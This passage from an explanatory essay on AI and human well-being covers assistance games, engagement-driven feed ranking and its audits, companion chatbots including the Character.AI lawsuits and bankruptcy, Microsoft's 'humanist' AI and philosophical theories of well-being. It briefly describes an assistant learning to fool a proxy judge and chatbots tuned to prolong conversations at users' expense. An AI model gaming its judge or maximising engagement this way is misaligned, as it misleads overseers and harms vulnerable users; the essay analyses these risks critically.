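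This argument is persuasive, but the Minecraft experiments do not test it. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train an assistant on human ratings for comparison, because more than half of an assistant's actions are just movements, and a rater could hardly judge whether stepping left was better than climbing. Their results show that assistance games work better than imitation in Minecraft, but not whether they work better than a good ratings system for chatbots.

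To apply the idea to language models, they suggest treating each message as an action and a written description of a task as the hidden goal. One language model would play the user, and another would read the description and judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant would then gain nothing by fooling the simulated user. The judge is still a proxy, though, and an assistant could learn to fool it instead. Hidden tests would work better for computer code, which either passes or fails them, but it is harder to imagine such a test for a conversation.

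### Care, and the seventeen-year-old

In his essay, Christian asks what a machine must do for its help to count as care. His main example is E. M. Forster's 1909 story "The Machine Stops", in which people live alone in small rooms while a Machine provides food, medicine and video calls. The Machine gives people much of what they ask for, but they lose the ability to support one another. Christian concludes that care has to help people care for each other and, where possible, stop needing the carer. Care also sometimes means refusing a request, since a system that simply inferred a compulsive gambler's goals from his behaviour would help him gamble.

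Christian lists several possible reasons for a refusal. The carer may have goals of her own, be acting for the person's future self, think that some of the person's goals matter more than others, or rely on an objective idea of what is good for people. An assistance game can include the person's future self and the ranking of their goals if θ covers the person's whole life. It cannot include the carer's separate goals, and it can use an objective idea of the good only if designers stop treating preferences as the final standard.

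The seventeen-year-old's homework suits an assistance game fairly well. The chatbot can work out from her questions whether she wants to understand the algebra, ask when it is unsure, and take her corrections as evidence. Her late-night conversations are harder to interpret. Suppose she would stay up talking on 90 percent of nights if she liked the chatbot's company best, and on 70 percent if she would rather be with friends but had nobody to call. If the chatbot began with even odds, one late night would raise its estimate of the chance that she likes its company best to only 56 percent. If it kept the same percentages, ten late nights in a row would raise the estimate to about 93 percent, and it might be confidently wrong about a girl who was just lonely for a fortnight.

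The chatbot could ask her whether she wants to go on. Suppose, using the numbers from the off-switch game, that at eleven o'clock another hour of talk has a 0.6 probability of comforting her, worth +10, and a 0.4 probability of leaving her exhausted for Thursday's test, worth −20. The chatbot should ask as long as she would judge this wrongly less than three times in seven. If she is so tired or unhappy that she would be wrong more often, it should say good night without asking. Under this theory, whether the chatbot should respect her choice or overrule it therefore depends on her error rate, which no company knows.

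The chatbot may also change what she wants. After a winter of these conversations, she may come to prefer it to her friends. The original assistance game assumes that her preferences, θ, are fixed, so a chatbot built on that model would treat the change as better evidence of what she had wanted all along.

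## Humane AI and the criticism of engagement

An assistance game scores the machine on what its user wants. Critics in the humane tradition start with the company, which chooses what to score and may earn more when people use its product for longer than is good for them. Other groups use similar words for different aims. A European research network called itself HumanE AI because it wanted systems that understand people and extend their abilities. Since 2025, Microsoft has described its plans for very advanced AI as "humanist".

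### The European HumanE AI network

The network grew out of a preparatory project that ran from March 2019 to April 2020. The project's report, *Toward AI Systems That Augment and Empower Humans by Understanding Us*, published on the European Commission's research site CORDIS, called for a "European brand of AI" that would put people, trust and European values first. It also argued that regulation which hindered innovation could not produce such AI.

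HumanE-AI-Net ran from September 2020 to August 2024, according to Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *HumanE-AI-Net*. The EU contributed €11,996,875, of which €210,000 went to FBK, an Italian research foundation. Paul Lukowicz of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence coordinated the project. Its description on CORDIS defines the core challenge as building robust AI that can "understand" people, adapt to complicated surroundings and behave appropriately in social settings, while respecting people's autonomy.

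In CORDIS's *Establishing a new era in human-AI collaboration*, Lukowicz compares the result to a "cognitive exoskeleton" that helps people do what they already want to do, but better. The network operated through small interdisciplinary projects. One showed surgeons images of a tumour and the surrounding tissue through glasses worn during pancreatic surgery. Another estimated air pollution without expensive roadside sensors, and a third built a chatbot to help migrants with official forms. The network also helped start an annual conference on hybrid human-artificial intelligence in 2022 because, Lukowicz said, the places where scientists publish and meet usually define their community.

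The conference has outlived the grant, which is an achievement by the standards for a research field. The evidence for the tools is weaker. The Commission's article relies on the coordinator's account and gives no figures on whether surgeons removed tumours more successfully or migrants made fewer mistakes. A system that understands people well enough to help them can also use that understanding to keep them watching, a difficulty with the agenda that Lukowicz's examples avoid.

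### Tristan Harris and the attention economy

In 2013 Tristan Harris, then at Google, circulated a slide deck asking his colleagues to distract people less and respect their attention. He later left Google, campaigned under the slogan "Time Well Spent", and in 2018 founded the Center for Humane Technology with Aza Raskin and Randima Fernando. Raskin had designed infinite scroll, which loads more of a page as the reader nears the bottom and so removes the point where she would have decided whether to continue.

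Harris argues that companies that sell advertising compete for people's limited attention, so a company that holds back loses users to one that doesn't. Asking designers to be considerate will therefore achieve little unless the business incentives change too.

Facebook soon tested part of this argument. In early 2018 Mark Zuckerberg adopted Harris's slogan and said that showing fewer viral videos had already cut time on Facebook by about 50 million hours a day. The company then changed its feed to favour "meaningful social interactions", counting a like as one point and a substantial comment as thirty. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported from leaked documents that Facebook's researchers had found the new formula rewarded outrage, since angry people write a lot of comments. Facebook had accepted a drop in time spent, so its incentives were not as rigid as Harris suggested, but it had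 replaced time spent with another proxy, the number of interactions weighted by type.

The Center turned to AI in March 2023, when Harris and Raskin gave a talk called "The AI Dilemma". They described social media as humanity's first contact with AI and generative AI as its second, and warned that companies would now compete for intimacy as well as attention. The talk also relied on a striking survey figure for how many AI researchers feared human extinction, without making clear that fewer than 200 people had answered the question. The warning about intimacy has held up better. A separate group, Building Humane Technology, has since turned similar principles into HumaneBench, a test of chatbots that Rumage (2025) describes in *Are Chatbots Acting In Our Best Interest?*

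### How ranking by engagement can work against users

A social media feed or video site usually chooses what to show in the following way.

1. The company records what each person saw and what she did next, such as liking, replying or lingering.
2. It trains a model on these records to predict how likely she is to do each of these things with any new post.
3. It multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results to give the post a score.
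4. It shows her the posts with the highest scores.
5. Her reactions become new training data, and the company keeps whichever version of the system people use most.
6. People who write posts or make videos notice what spreads and produce more of it.

The weights strongly affect which posts a reader sees first. In the code that Twitter published in 2023, a predicted like had a weight of 0.5 and a predicted reply 13.5. Suppose a reader has a 10 percent chance of liking a friend's holiday photograph and a 1 percent chance of replying. On these two actions, the photograph scores 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 13.5 = 0.185. An insulting political post that she has a 4 percent chance of liking and a 3 percent chance of replying to scores 0.425, so she sees the insult first, even if nobody at the company wants this.

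Viewing time has the same weakness as a measure. Suppose people watch video A for 20 minutes and 30 percent of them later call it worthwhile, while people watch video B for 8 minutes and 80 percent later call it worthwhile. Ranking by viewing time would put A first, even though a larger share of viewers found B worthwhile.

| | Video A | Video B |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per viewer | 20 | 8 |
| Share who later call it worthwhile | 30% | 80% |
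| Worthwhile minutes per viewer | 6 | 6.4 |
| Worthwhile minutes in an hour of similar videos | 18 | 48 |

A ranks first by minutes, but B ranks narrowly first by worthwhile minutes. The difference grows when a viewer has a fixed hour to spend, because watching A leaves her less time for anything better. But worthwhile minutes are also a proxy, and they still favour length. A 40-minute video that only 20 percent of viewers found worthwhile would score 8 worthwhile minutes and beat both.

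A large catalogue makes the problem worse. People keep watching some videos because the videos are good, and others because they are waiting for a promised answer that never comes. Watch time alone cannot distinguish the two, so a system that selects the small fraction of videos watched longest, out of millions, will find many that are unusually good and many that are unusually hard to stop watching.

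### What the Twitter audit found

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023; final version 2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested whether a real ranking system gives people what they say they want. Russell's centre at Berkeley funded the study, so human-compatible AI and the criticism of engagement are closer in practice than in theory.

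The researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users over two weeks in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown each person and hid them during collection. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. Because the recent tweets came from accounts people had chosen to follow, the researchers could separate the algorithm's effect from the effect of following angry people.

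Milli and colleagues measured differences in standard deviations, which express an effect relative to how much tweets ordinarily vary.

| Outcome, compared with the most recent tweets | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the writer | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 |
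| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

If anger scores followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would make the average tweet chosen by the algorithm angrier than about 68 percent of recent tweets. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the service with the algorithm than without it. But people said they preferred the algorithm's choices only very slightly overall, and they liked its political choices less than recent political tweets.

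The researchers then ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by the survey answers. This feed was happier, less angry and less partisan. Much of the improvement came from removing tweets by political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Ranking tweets by what people say they want can therefore make a feed more comfortable to read even if it is no fairer.

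The audit captured only one moment. Its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and they rated ten tweets one by one, which is unlike scrolling. The audit also treated the choice of accounts to follow as the user's own, though an algorithm gradually influences that choice by selecting which accounts people come across.

### Experiments that changed people's feeds

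Field experiments have changed what people see for weeks or months. In 2020 Andrew Guess and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the American election. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but their hostility to the other party did not measurably change.

Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues took a more targeted approach in a study published in *Science* in 2025. During the 2024 election campaign, 1,256 users of X (formerly Twitter) installed a browser extension that used a language model to find posts expressing partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes. For ten days, it moved these posts down the feed for some people and up for others. People who saw fewer of the posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt about two points colder. The shift is small,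 but the researchers estimated that it equals about three years of the usual change in such feelings in the United States.

*The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm*, published in *Nature* in 2026 by Germain Gauthier and colleagues, describes a 2023 experiment that assigned nearly 5,000 American users to an algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks. People who switched to the algorithmic feed used X more and moved towards conservative positions on some current issues. Those who switched to the chronological feed did not move back, probably in part because they kept following the conservative activists the algorithm had shown them. This supports the worry about the audit's comparison feed, and it may explain why turning off an algorithm has often shown little effect.

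These experiments give good evidence that ranking changes what people see and how long they stay. The evidence that it changes their attitudes is weaker and depends on what the researchers alter. Political attitudes also do not show whether someone's life is going better.

### When time spent is evidence of value

Defenders of engagement reply that people are free to leave. Someone who reads a novel until two in the morning has shown how much she likes it, and a company that ignored such signals would make duller products. Surveys have faults too, because people claim to want documentaries and then watch something else. The audit partly supports this side, since users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall. Companies also have far more data on clicks than on considered opinions, which few users supply.

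The objection is a strong argument against discarding engagement data but a weaker one for maximising engagement, because the same amount of time can mean different things in different circumstances. If a person chose a novel, could easily put it down and is glad the next day that she read it, the two hours she spent on it are excellent evidence that she values it. They are poorer evidence if the next chapter started automatically and she had meant to sleep.

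People may also use a product mainly because others do. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found in 2023 that American students wanted about $59 on average to give up TikTok for four weeks if their fellow students stayed, but would have paid about $28 on average for everyone to leave together. Their daily use showed that they did not want to leave alone, even though many would have preferred that nobody used TikTok.

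Engineers can combine the signals. Milli and colleagues describe one method that counts clicks and time spent only to the extent that they predict what people say they value, and another that measures whether people later return voluntarily. Returning is better evidence of value than staying because the person has had a break in which to think, although compulsive gamblers and lonely people with nowhere else to go also return.

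### Companion chatbots

A chatbot that optimises engagement has many more ways to keep a user's attention than a feed does, because it writes each message for that user, while a feed can only choose among existing posts. The topics that keep users talking longest may be their own worries.

In 2023, Robert Irvine and colleagues at Chai Research, which runs a chatbot service, trained a separate model to predict signs of interest in users' conversations, such as whether a user carried on after a reply. The chatbot generated several possible replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted engagement. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, conversations became up to 70 percent longer, and over 30 percent more users came back. The researchers presented this as progress towards more entertaining chatbots, which it may have been, but they did not measure whether users were better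 off.

Character.AI, which lets people talk to chatbots that play invented or famous characters, became the best-known case of harm. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had formed an intense attachment to one of its characters. The Center for Humane Technology advised on the case. Other families also sued, including that of Juliana Peralta, who was 13. A complaint by the Kentucky Attorney General alleges that the product has more than 20 million monthly users and encourages suicide, self-injury, isolation and psychological manipulation. In late 2025 the company barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters.

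Character.ai filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*). In *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, Koebler (2026) concludes from the court documents that the business would have been unsustainable even without its legal costs.

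The figures support that reading. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which relays Koebler's reporting, the company spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024, $10 million a month in 2025, and about $7 million a month from January to August 2026 ($56.1 million in total). Its total revenue peaked at $5.3 million a month, less than its average monthly computing bill in any of these years.

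The cost of running chatbots complicates Harris's argument about social media. Showing someone another post costs a social media company almost nothing and makes room for another advertisement. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) points out that a chatbot company's computing costs rise with every conversation. If a subscriber pays a fixed monthly fee, a long conversation loses the company money unless it keeps her subscribing. Character.AI added advertising only in mid-2025.

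A company with investors can still have reasons to pursue engagement at a loss. Character.AI was valued at $1 billion in 2023, long before its revenue matched that valuation, and in court it described its "large and engaged user base" as an achievement. But Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that state attorneys general told the court any sale must deal with child safety and the privacy of users' chats. According to CBS News, the company said that it would keep operating while it looked for a buyer and that Disney had agreed to pay $20 million to license the company's intellectual property.

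The bankruptcy therefore does not show that harming users ruins a company, or that engagement pays. The lawsuits are more relevant to what caused the harm, but they contain allegations, and the settlements that Character.AI and Google reached with several families in January 2026 left the question undecided. A teenager may seek out a chatbot because they are already in despair, though the conversations can still have made things worse. Poor safeguards can also make a chatbot dangerous even if nobody trained it to keep people talking. To show that engagement was the cause, a researcher would need records of which versions the company tested and why it kept the ones it did, and ideally a comparison of how users of each version fared.

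The company's cost-cutting gives some support to the defenders of engagement. It replaced some models that users liked with cheaper ones, and 404 Media quoted a user who found the replacement "lobotomized" and generic. Users had evidently valued something in the old characters, and their long conversations were partly a sign of that.

### What "humanist" commits Microsoft to

Microsoft's version of "humane" AI, which it called "humanist" superintelligence, followed a change in its agreement with OpenAI. According to Fortune (2025), the agreement had barred Microsoft from pursuing human-level AI by itself and limited the size of the models it could train. When those limits ended, Microsoft formed a new team under Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who had helped to start the Partnership on AI. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) promised advanced AI "in service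 of" people, with limited autonomy and a preference for specific fields such as medicine.

Most of the essay is about control, so it has more in common with AI safety research than with Harris's criticism of feeds. The exception is its promise of an AI companion for everyone who wants one, which would be willing to push back in the user's interests and would "support, rather than replace, human connection". That is a good description of what critics of Character.AI wanted. But the essay gives no measure of human connection and no rule for what Microsoft would do if users were better off with a companion they used less.

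Suleyman has made two firmer statements. He told Bloomberg that Microsoft would stop developing a system that might "run away from us" (*Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence*, 2025), though the pledge depends on who judges the danger. He has also ruled out erotic chatbots, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Says No to 'Sexy Chatbots'*. This commitment is narrow, but anyone can check whether Microsoft keeps it, and Microsoft gives up customers whom competitors want.

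In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models and asked the public to comment. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the 37-page draft is meant to guide development from 2027. It begins from the premise that "people matter more than AI", which the blogger Reece (2026) welcomed as a rejection of AI as humanity's peer. Herrera (2026) writes in *Microsoft AI chief* that the code sets out a chain of command and limits what models may do. Hennis (2026) notes in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* that it covers only Microsoft's own models, not those the company hosts for other developers. A start-up could therefore use another developer's model to run an AI companion on Microsoft's computers without having to follow the code.

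People lower down in a company may make the decisions that matter most to users. The aggregator tokenfeed carried a report that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had stopped a vice-president's plan to make an AI agent called Scout addictive. The report is second-hand and therefore weak evidence. If it is true, Microsoft acted consistently with its language, but only because the plan reached an executive who objected.

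### The seventeen-year-old's extra fifty minutes

The student who keeps talking to a chatbot for 50 minutes after finishing her essay has ordinary reasons. In Microsoft's (2026) research with students, 59 percent thought their peers might confide in a chatbot to avoid being judged, although the students ranked emotional support last among AI's benefits.

Suppose the company asks her each morning about the night before, and she says the 50 minutes were worthwhile 40 percent of the time. With a version of the chatbot that winds down after 15 minutes and asks whether she has phoned her friend, she says the time was worthwhile 80 percent of the time. The long version still averages more worthwhile minutes, 20 compared with 12. But if the company subtracts a minute for every minute she regrets, the long version scores −10 and the short one 9.

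A humane designer would prefer the second calculation, but somebody has to decide how much weight to give regret. It is also paternalistic, at least potentially, for the chatbot to wind down the conversation when she wants to go on. The morning survey can also miss slower harm. She might rate every night worthwhile all winter while her friend gradually stops expecting her to call.

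## What well-being means and why preferences may not capture it

If the seventeen-year-old says in a morning survey that last night's conversation was worthwhile, she may mean that she enjoyed it, that she got what she wanted, or that it did her some good. Philosophers have built a different theory of well-being on each of these ideas. The theories differ most on cases where people are happy with something that may be bad for them.

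### Four accounts of a good life

In philosophy, a person's well-being is what is ultimately good for her. It differs from what is useful to her and from what is morally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a gift to charity, which may be morally good and help other people whether or not it is good for the giver.

Hedonists hold that well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham measured a pleasure mainly by its duration and intensity. The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which could make someone believe she was writing a great novel when she wasn't, and give her the full experience of doing it. Nozick thought it would be a mistake to plug in, because people want to do things as well as feel that they are doing them. Hedonists can reply that people get more pleasure from novels and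 friendships if they believe these matter for their own sake, so the intuition against the machine may be a useful habit rather than evidence against hedonism.

Desire theorists hold that well-being consists in getting what you want. The would-be novelist wants to write a novel, so the machine leaves her desire unsatisfied. Economists adopted this theory partly because they can observe choices but not pleasure. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes two scholars who call desire theory the dominant view among economists and philosophers.

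The simplest desire theory counts every desire, including those whose satisfaction does a person no good. Derek Parfit imagines a free drug that gives no pleasure but makes its users want it badly every morning. An addict with a lifelong supply would satisfy thousands of strong desires and gain nothing from it. Some desire theorists therefore give priority to what a person wants for her life as a whole. Others count only informed desires, because people can choose without knowing the alternatives, as when a young monk chooses to stay in his monastery with no idea what life outside is like.

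According to objective list theories, some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Friendship and knowledge are on most lists. Critics call these theories elitist. In reply, some philosophers hold that friendship benefits a person only if she also enjoys or wants it.

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed the capability approach, which focuses on what people are really able to do and be. Someone who is fasting and someone who is starving both go without food, but only the first could eat. Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities, including living with and caring for others, while Sen leaves the list to public discussion. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) summarises London and Heidari's standard for AI, under which assistance is beneficial if it expands people's effective opportunities to pursue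 their plans and well-being without paternalism, deception, exploitation or domination.

Researchers seldom say which theory of well-being they hold, but the work under each label tends towards one. Russell's human-compatible AI assumes a version of desire theory that covers a person's whole life. Human-centered designers measure satisfaction and success at tasks, though their concern for skill and control is closer to the capability approach. Human-centric law is also closer to that approach, since a right protects an option without requiring anyone to use it. Humane AI relies on objective goods such as attention and friendship. The Center for Humane Technology's *What's at Stake* announces work on the norms and rights needed to preserve "what makes life meaningful", which assumes that some things make life meaningful.

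### A companion that has replaced her friends

Suppose that a year later the student's friends have stopped calling. She talks to the chatbot every evening, feels content, and honestly says she prefers it to her friends.

| Theory | Is she doing well? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | Yes, while the contentment lasts | Friends would have given her more pleasure over her lifetime |
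| Present desires | Yes | She starts to want something else |
| Informed desires | Unclear | What she would want if she knew close friendship well |
| Objective goods | Not in one important respect | The chatbot counts as a real friend |
| Capabilities | Only if she could still make friends | She loses or regains the confidence and contacts to do so |

The desire theorist's answer also depends on what the chatbot user wants. If she wants someone to talk to, she has that. If she wants someone to care about her and the chatbot does not, her desire is unsatisfied even though she feels satisfied. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* describes a similar case, in which a woman is happy because she falsely believes that her husband adores her. On one theory, she has happiness but not well-being. This objection doesn't apply to a user who has no illusions about the chatbot and likes it anyway.

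The capability approach raises the question that is easiest to investigate, which is whether she would have anyone to ring if the company closed tomorrow. Users of Character.AI faced that risk when it filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. If she would have no one, she is in a precarious position even on a happy evening.

### Tasioulas's argument against maximising preferences

John Tasioulas, who directs Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, thinks leading figures in AI have adopted a preference-based ethics almost by default. His main example in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (2022) is Russell's *Human Compatible*.

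1. Ethics asks what makes a life go well and what people owe to others.
2. The preference-based view answers the first question with satisfied preferences and the second with a duty to maximise them.
3. Maximising a total can override people's rights. If enough Roman spectators want to see lions eat a few Christians, their preferences outweigh those of the victims.
4. Preferences can also be racist or sexist, rest on false information, or be adaptations to oppression.
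5. People therefore have to ask what their preferences should be, and the preferences they already have cannot settle that.
6. So preferences cannot be the ultimate standard of value.

The third step is a good objection to adding up benefits, but it applies equally to a machine that maximises total friendship, so it gives no reason to doubt that one person's well-being consists in satisfied preferences. Racist preferences give no reason to doubt this either, since the main objection to satisfying them is what happens to other people. Misinformed and adapted preferences are more relevant. A defender of the view can deal with misinformed preferences by counting only informed ones, so much of the argument about well-being depends on adapted preferences.

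The fifth step can also be challenged. A smoker who wishes she didn't want cigarettes is judging one preference by another. Tasioulas knows that philosophers have revised the theory to meet objections, but complains that Russell hardly acknowledges in his book how contestable it is. The complaint is fair, but it leaves much of Russell's programme intact. A machine that was uncertain about what is good for people, rather than about what they prefer, would still have a reason to accept correction.

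As an alternative, Tasioulas proposes a "humanistic" ethics with three features. The first is a plurality of values. Well-being includes achievement, understanding, friendship and play, and no single value such as trustworthiness can replace them all. Sometimes there is no best option. Teaching may suit someone better than surgery without being the single best profession for her, so a careers program that always named a best profession would sometimes name one where none exists.

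The second is the importance of procedures. Cancer patients may want the most accurate diagnosis and not mind whether a doctor or a program makes it. But a defendant sentenced by a machine loses something even if the sentence is less biased, because the rule of law involves citizens answering to one another.

The third is participation. Tasioulas thinks well-being requires successful engagement in worthwhile pursuits, so a government could not provide it by putting a happiness drug in the water supply. For the same reason, a basic income would not make up for mass job losses unless people could find comparable fulfilment elsewhere. Participation also includes a share in democratic decisions about technology.

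Participation explains well why an essay the chatbot writes is not the student's achievement. It is less useful for criticising her evening conversations with the chatbot, since she takes an active part in them. To criticise those conversations, Tasioulas would have to say that friendship is a separate good which the chatbot doesn't provide.

### What a ranking leaves out

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) apply similar objections to AI engineering. They criticise four common assumptions: that people's behaviour roughly maximises the satisfaction of their preferences, that rational agents maximise expected utility, that an AI system serving one person should satisfy that person's preferences, and that one serving many people should satisfy their combined preferences.

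Their first objection is that a preference contains very little information, only that someone ranks one option above another and not why. The student may prefer the chatbot to a friend because it is funnier or because she is afraid of being judged. We would predict different behavior in each case if she met a kinder friend. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want systems to model how people evaluate options by values such as honesty and health, how people weigh those values where they can, and how they only then decide.

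They also deny that people can always rank their options. A utility function gives each option one number, which doesn't fit some ordinary choices. Suppose the student cannot choose between a university near home and a better course far away, and still cannot choose when offered an extra £100 for the nearer one. No pair of numbers can represent her preferences, because if the two original options had equal numbers, the £100 would make her prefer the nearer university, and if one had a higher number, she would already prefer it.

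Economists' standard reply is that someone could exploit her. She might trade the near university plus £100 for the far one, then trade the far one for the near university alone, and end up £100 poorer. But she can avoid this by never accepting an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. She would then refuse the second trade, so incomplete preferences need not be irrational.

The third objection is that people's preferences change, not only as they learn but also as they adapt to their circumstances. *The Intercepted Self* (2025) points out that preferences shape behaviour and behaviour also shapes preferences, so an assistant may help create the tastes it later serves. According to *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), even methods designed for a plurality of values treat preferences as uniform and static.

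Combining many people's preferences raises further problems. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi implies that, under certain conditions, an AI system serving *n* people must maximise a weighted sum of their utilities, U = w₁U₁ + … + wₙUₙ. One condition is that everyone has a complete ranking of the possible outcomes, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject. They add that what people were asked also matters. Most users might say they would enjoy a chatbot that copies copyrighted stories, but that doesn't show they think the copying is right. Giving copyright holders a veto might be fairer.

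Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a general assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant, negotiated by everyone with a stake. Such an assistant admits when it is unsure what the user wants, doesn't pretend to know the answer to a hard choice, lets the user's values change without manipulating them, and respects other people. They argue that developers already do something like this, because the people who rate chatbots usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless rather than whether they personally like it. They also accept a single score for narrow tasks such as maths homework, so their criticism applies much less to helping the student with algebra than to influencing how she spends her evenings.

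### How defenders of preferences can reply

One reply is that a machine should serve the preferences people would have after learning more and reflecting. This works well for the monk, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider it only a partial solution, because someone whose preferences drift or adapt may be no better informed afterward.

It also has a problem in theory. If the student does not want friends, giving her friends satisfies none of her desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that if we say friends would still benefit her because she would want them if she were better informed, we have switched to an objective list and are using imaginary desires to decide what goes on it. A fully informed person may also still make a strange choice. John Rawls imagined a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's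 lawns. Some philosophers accept that this would be the best life for her, while others think the example refutes the theory.

Another reply is to be stricter about what counts as a desire. *AI Wellbeing* cites the philosopher Chris Heathwood, who argues that only desires involving genuine attraction contribute to well-being, not mere tendencies to behave. On this view, someone who scrolls compulsively, without being attracted to it, gains nothing from another hour. This answers the objection but makes the theory harder for engineers to use, since clicks and minutes measure only behaviour.

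The strongest reply concerns who would choose the goods. List theorists rely on considered intuitions, and people whose intuitions differ have good reason to distrust a list written by a chatbot company. Preferences at least come from the person whose life it is. This argument supports using preferences as evidence and as a limit on other people's power, but it doesn't show that well-being consists in them. A list theorist can believe that friendship is good for nearly everyone and still think the student knows better than any company which friends to have. She and Russell would often build the same machine, but they would disagree about cases where the machine has shaped the preferences it relies on.

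### Positive computing and IEEE 7010

Some designers have tried to build for well-being even though philosophers disagree about what it is. In their 2014 book *Positive Computing*, Rafael Calvo, an engineer, and Dorian Peters, a designer, drew on psychological research into factors such as autonomy, empathy and self-awareness. They distinguished products whose designers treat harm to well-being as a fault to fix, products that actively support well-being while serving another purpose, and products whose whole purpose is well-being. A homework chatbot could fit the first category if its designers changed it to avoid keeping students up late, and the second if it made students more confident in their own writing.

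A more formal attempt comes from IEEE, the international engineering association, whose *Recommended Practice for Assessing the Impact of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (2020) is usually known as IEEE 7010. It defines well-being broadly, as the lasting physical, mental and social flourishing of people and communities whose economic needs are met in a thriving environment. Schiff, Ayesh and colleagues, who helped to write the recommended practice, explain in their paper *IEEE 7010* (2020) that it is voluntary, and that a recommended practice is stricter than a guide but less strict than a standard that adherents must follow.

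Its procedure has five activities. First, the chatbot's makers would identify and consult the people it affects, including students, parents and teachers. Second, they would choose indicators from twelve domains: feelings, life satisfaction, psychological well-being, health, community, culture, education, economy, work, government, environment and human settlements. Third, they would collect data from users and a similar group of other people, both before students start using the chatbot and over time afterwards. Fourth, they would analyse the results and improve the product. Fifth, they would repeat the process.

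Estimating a chatbot's effect on well-being requires comparing its users with similar non-users. Suppose users' average loneliness rises from 5.0 to 5.8 on a ten-point scale during a school year, while that of similar non-users rises from 5.0 to 5.5. Only 0.3 points of the users' 0.8-point increase remain to be explained. The chatbot may not have caused even that, since students whose friendships are failing may be more likely to start using it. Schiff and colleagues acknowledge that finding the cause is difficult, but argue that companies should improve their assessments rather than abandon them.

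Choosing indicators also reopens the philosophical dispute. Related guidance from IEEE lists scales for life satisfaction, a scale of twelve positive and negative feelings, and scales of flourishing. The contented companion user could score well on life satisfaction and feelings but badly on flourishing, where some questions concern relationships. The standard shows such results side by side on a dashboard, which a pluralist like Tasioulas might welcome, but a manager still has to decide which version of the chatbot to release.

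Schiff and colleagues knew of no case studies when the standard came out. IEEE authorised a follow-up project on how to apply it in November 2021 and still lists it as active. The standard helps companies notice harm if they already want to know about it, but it gives other companies little reason to look.

### Kido and Takadama's "Well-being AI"

The computer scientists Takashi Kido and Keiki Takadama have developed another vocabulary at AAAI's symposia on AI and well-being. The call for their 2017 meeting (AAAI, 2017) described Well-being AI as information technology meant to make people happier and help them realise their full potential. It criticised workplaces that supply stress, endless caffeine and junk food. The technical challenges it listed included putting people's subjective knowledge about health into a form computers can use and making the reasoning of deep-learning systems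 understandable.

The definition combines two theories. Happiness is the hedonist's goal, while realising human potential is closer to the objective list. A hard year of music practice may help someone realise their potential while making them less happy. The emphasis changed in the later symposia. Robophilosophy's *Achieving Wellbeing AI* quotes the 2022 organisers, who contrasted wellbeing AI with "productive AI", which puts economic values first. For the 2023 symposium, *The Challenges for Socially Responsible AI for Well-being* (Kido and Takadama, 2023) stressed fairness, transparency and safety.

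Their 2025 symposium was on "human-compatible AI". Kido and Takadama (2025), in *Challenges in Human-Compatible AI for Well-Being*, cite Russell on preferences and uncertainty, but also include personalised health care and education, interpretable systems, support for creativity, and ethical design principles. Kido (2025), in *Human-Compatible AI and AI-Powered Science*, adds trust, accountability and support for people's thinking. These aims are separate from Russell's method, although both go by the same name. A medical program that protects privacy and explains its advice could meet many of them while maximising a fixed objective, which Russell wants to avoid, and a machine that follows his principles might be unable to explain anything.

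Kido gives Well-being AI three dimensions (psychological well-being, cognitive growth and social engagement) and lists digital companionship among the tools that could reduce isolation. The companion that replaced the student's friends may increase it. In *Will AI Light Up Human Creativity or Replace It?*, Kido and Takadama (2026) make a similar point about creative work. They argue that the same model can have opposite effects on people who think critically while writing with AI and people who habitually accept its output. These papers set an agenda but report no experiments. Other researchers have built the tests of flourishing.

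### Ideas of a good life in different cultures

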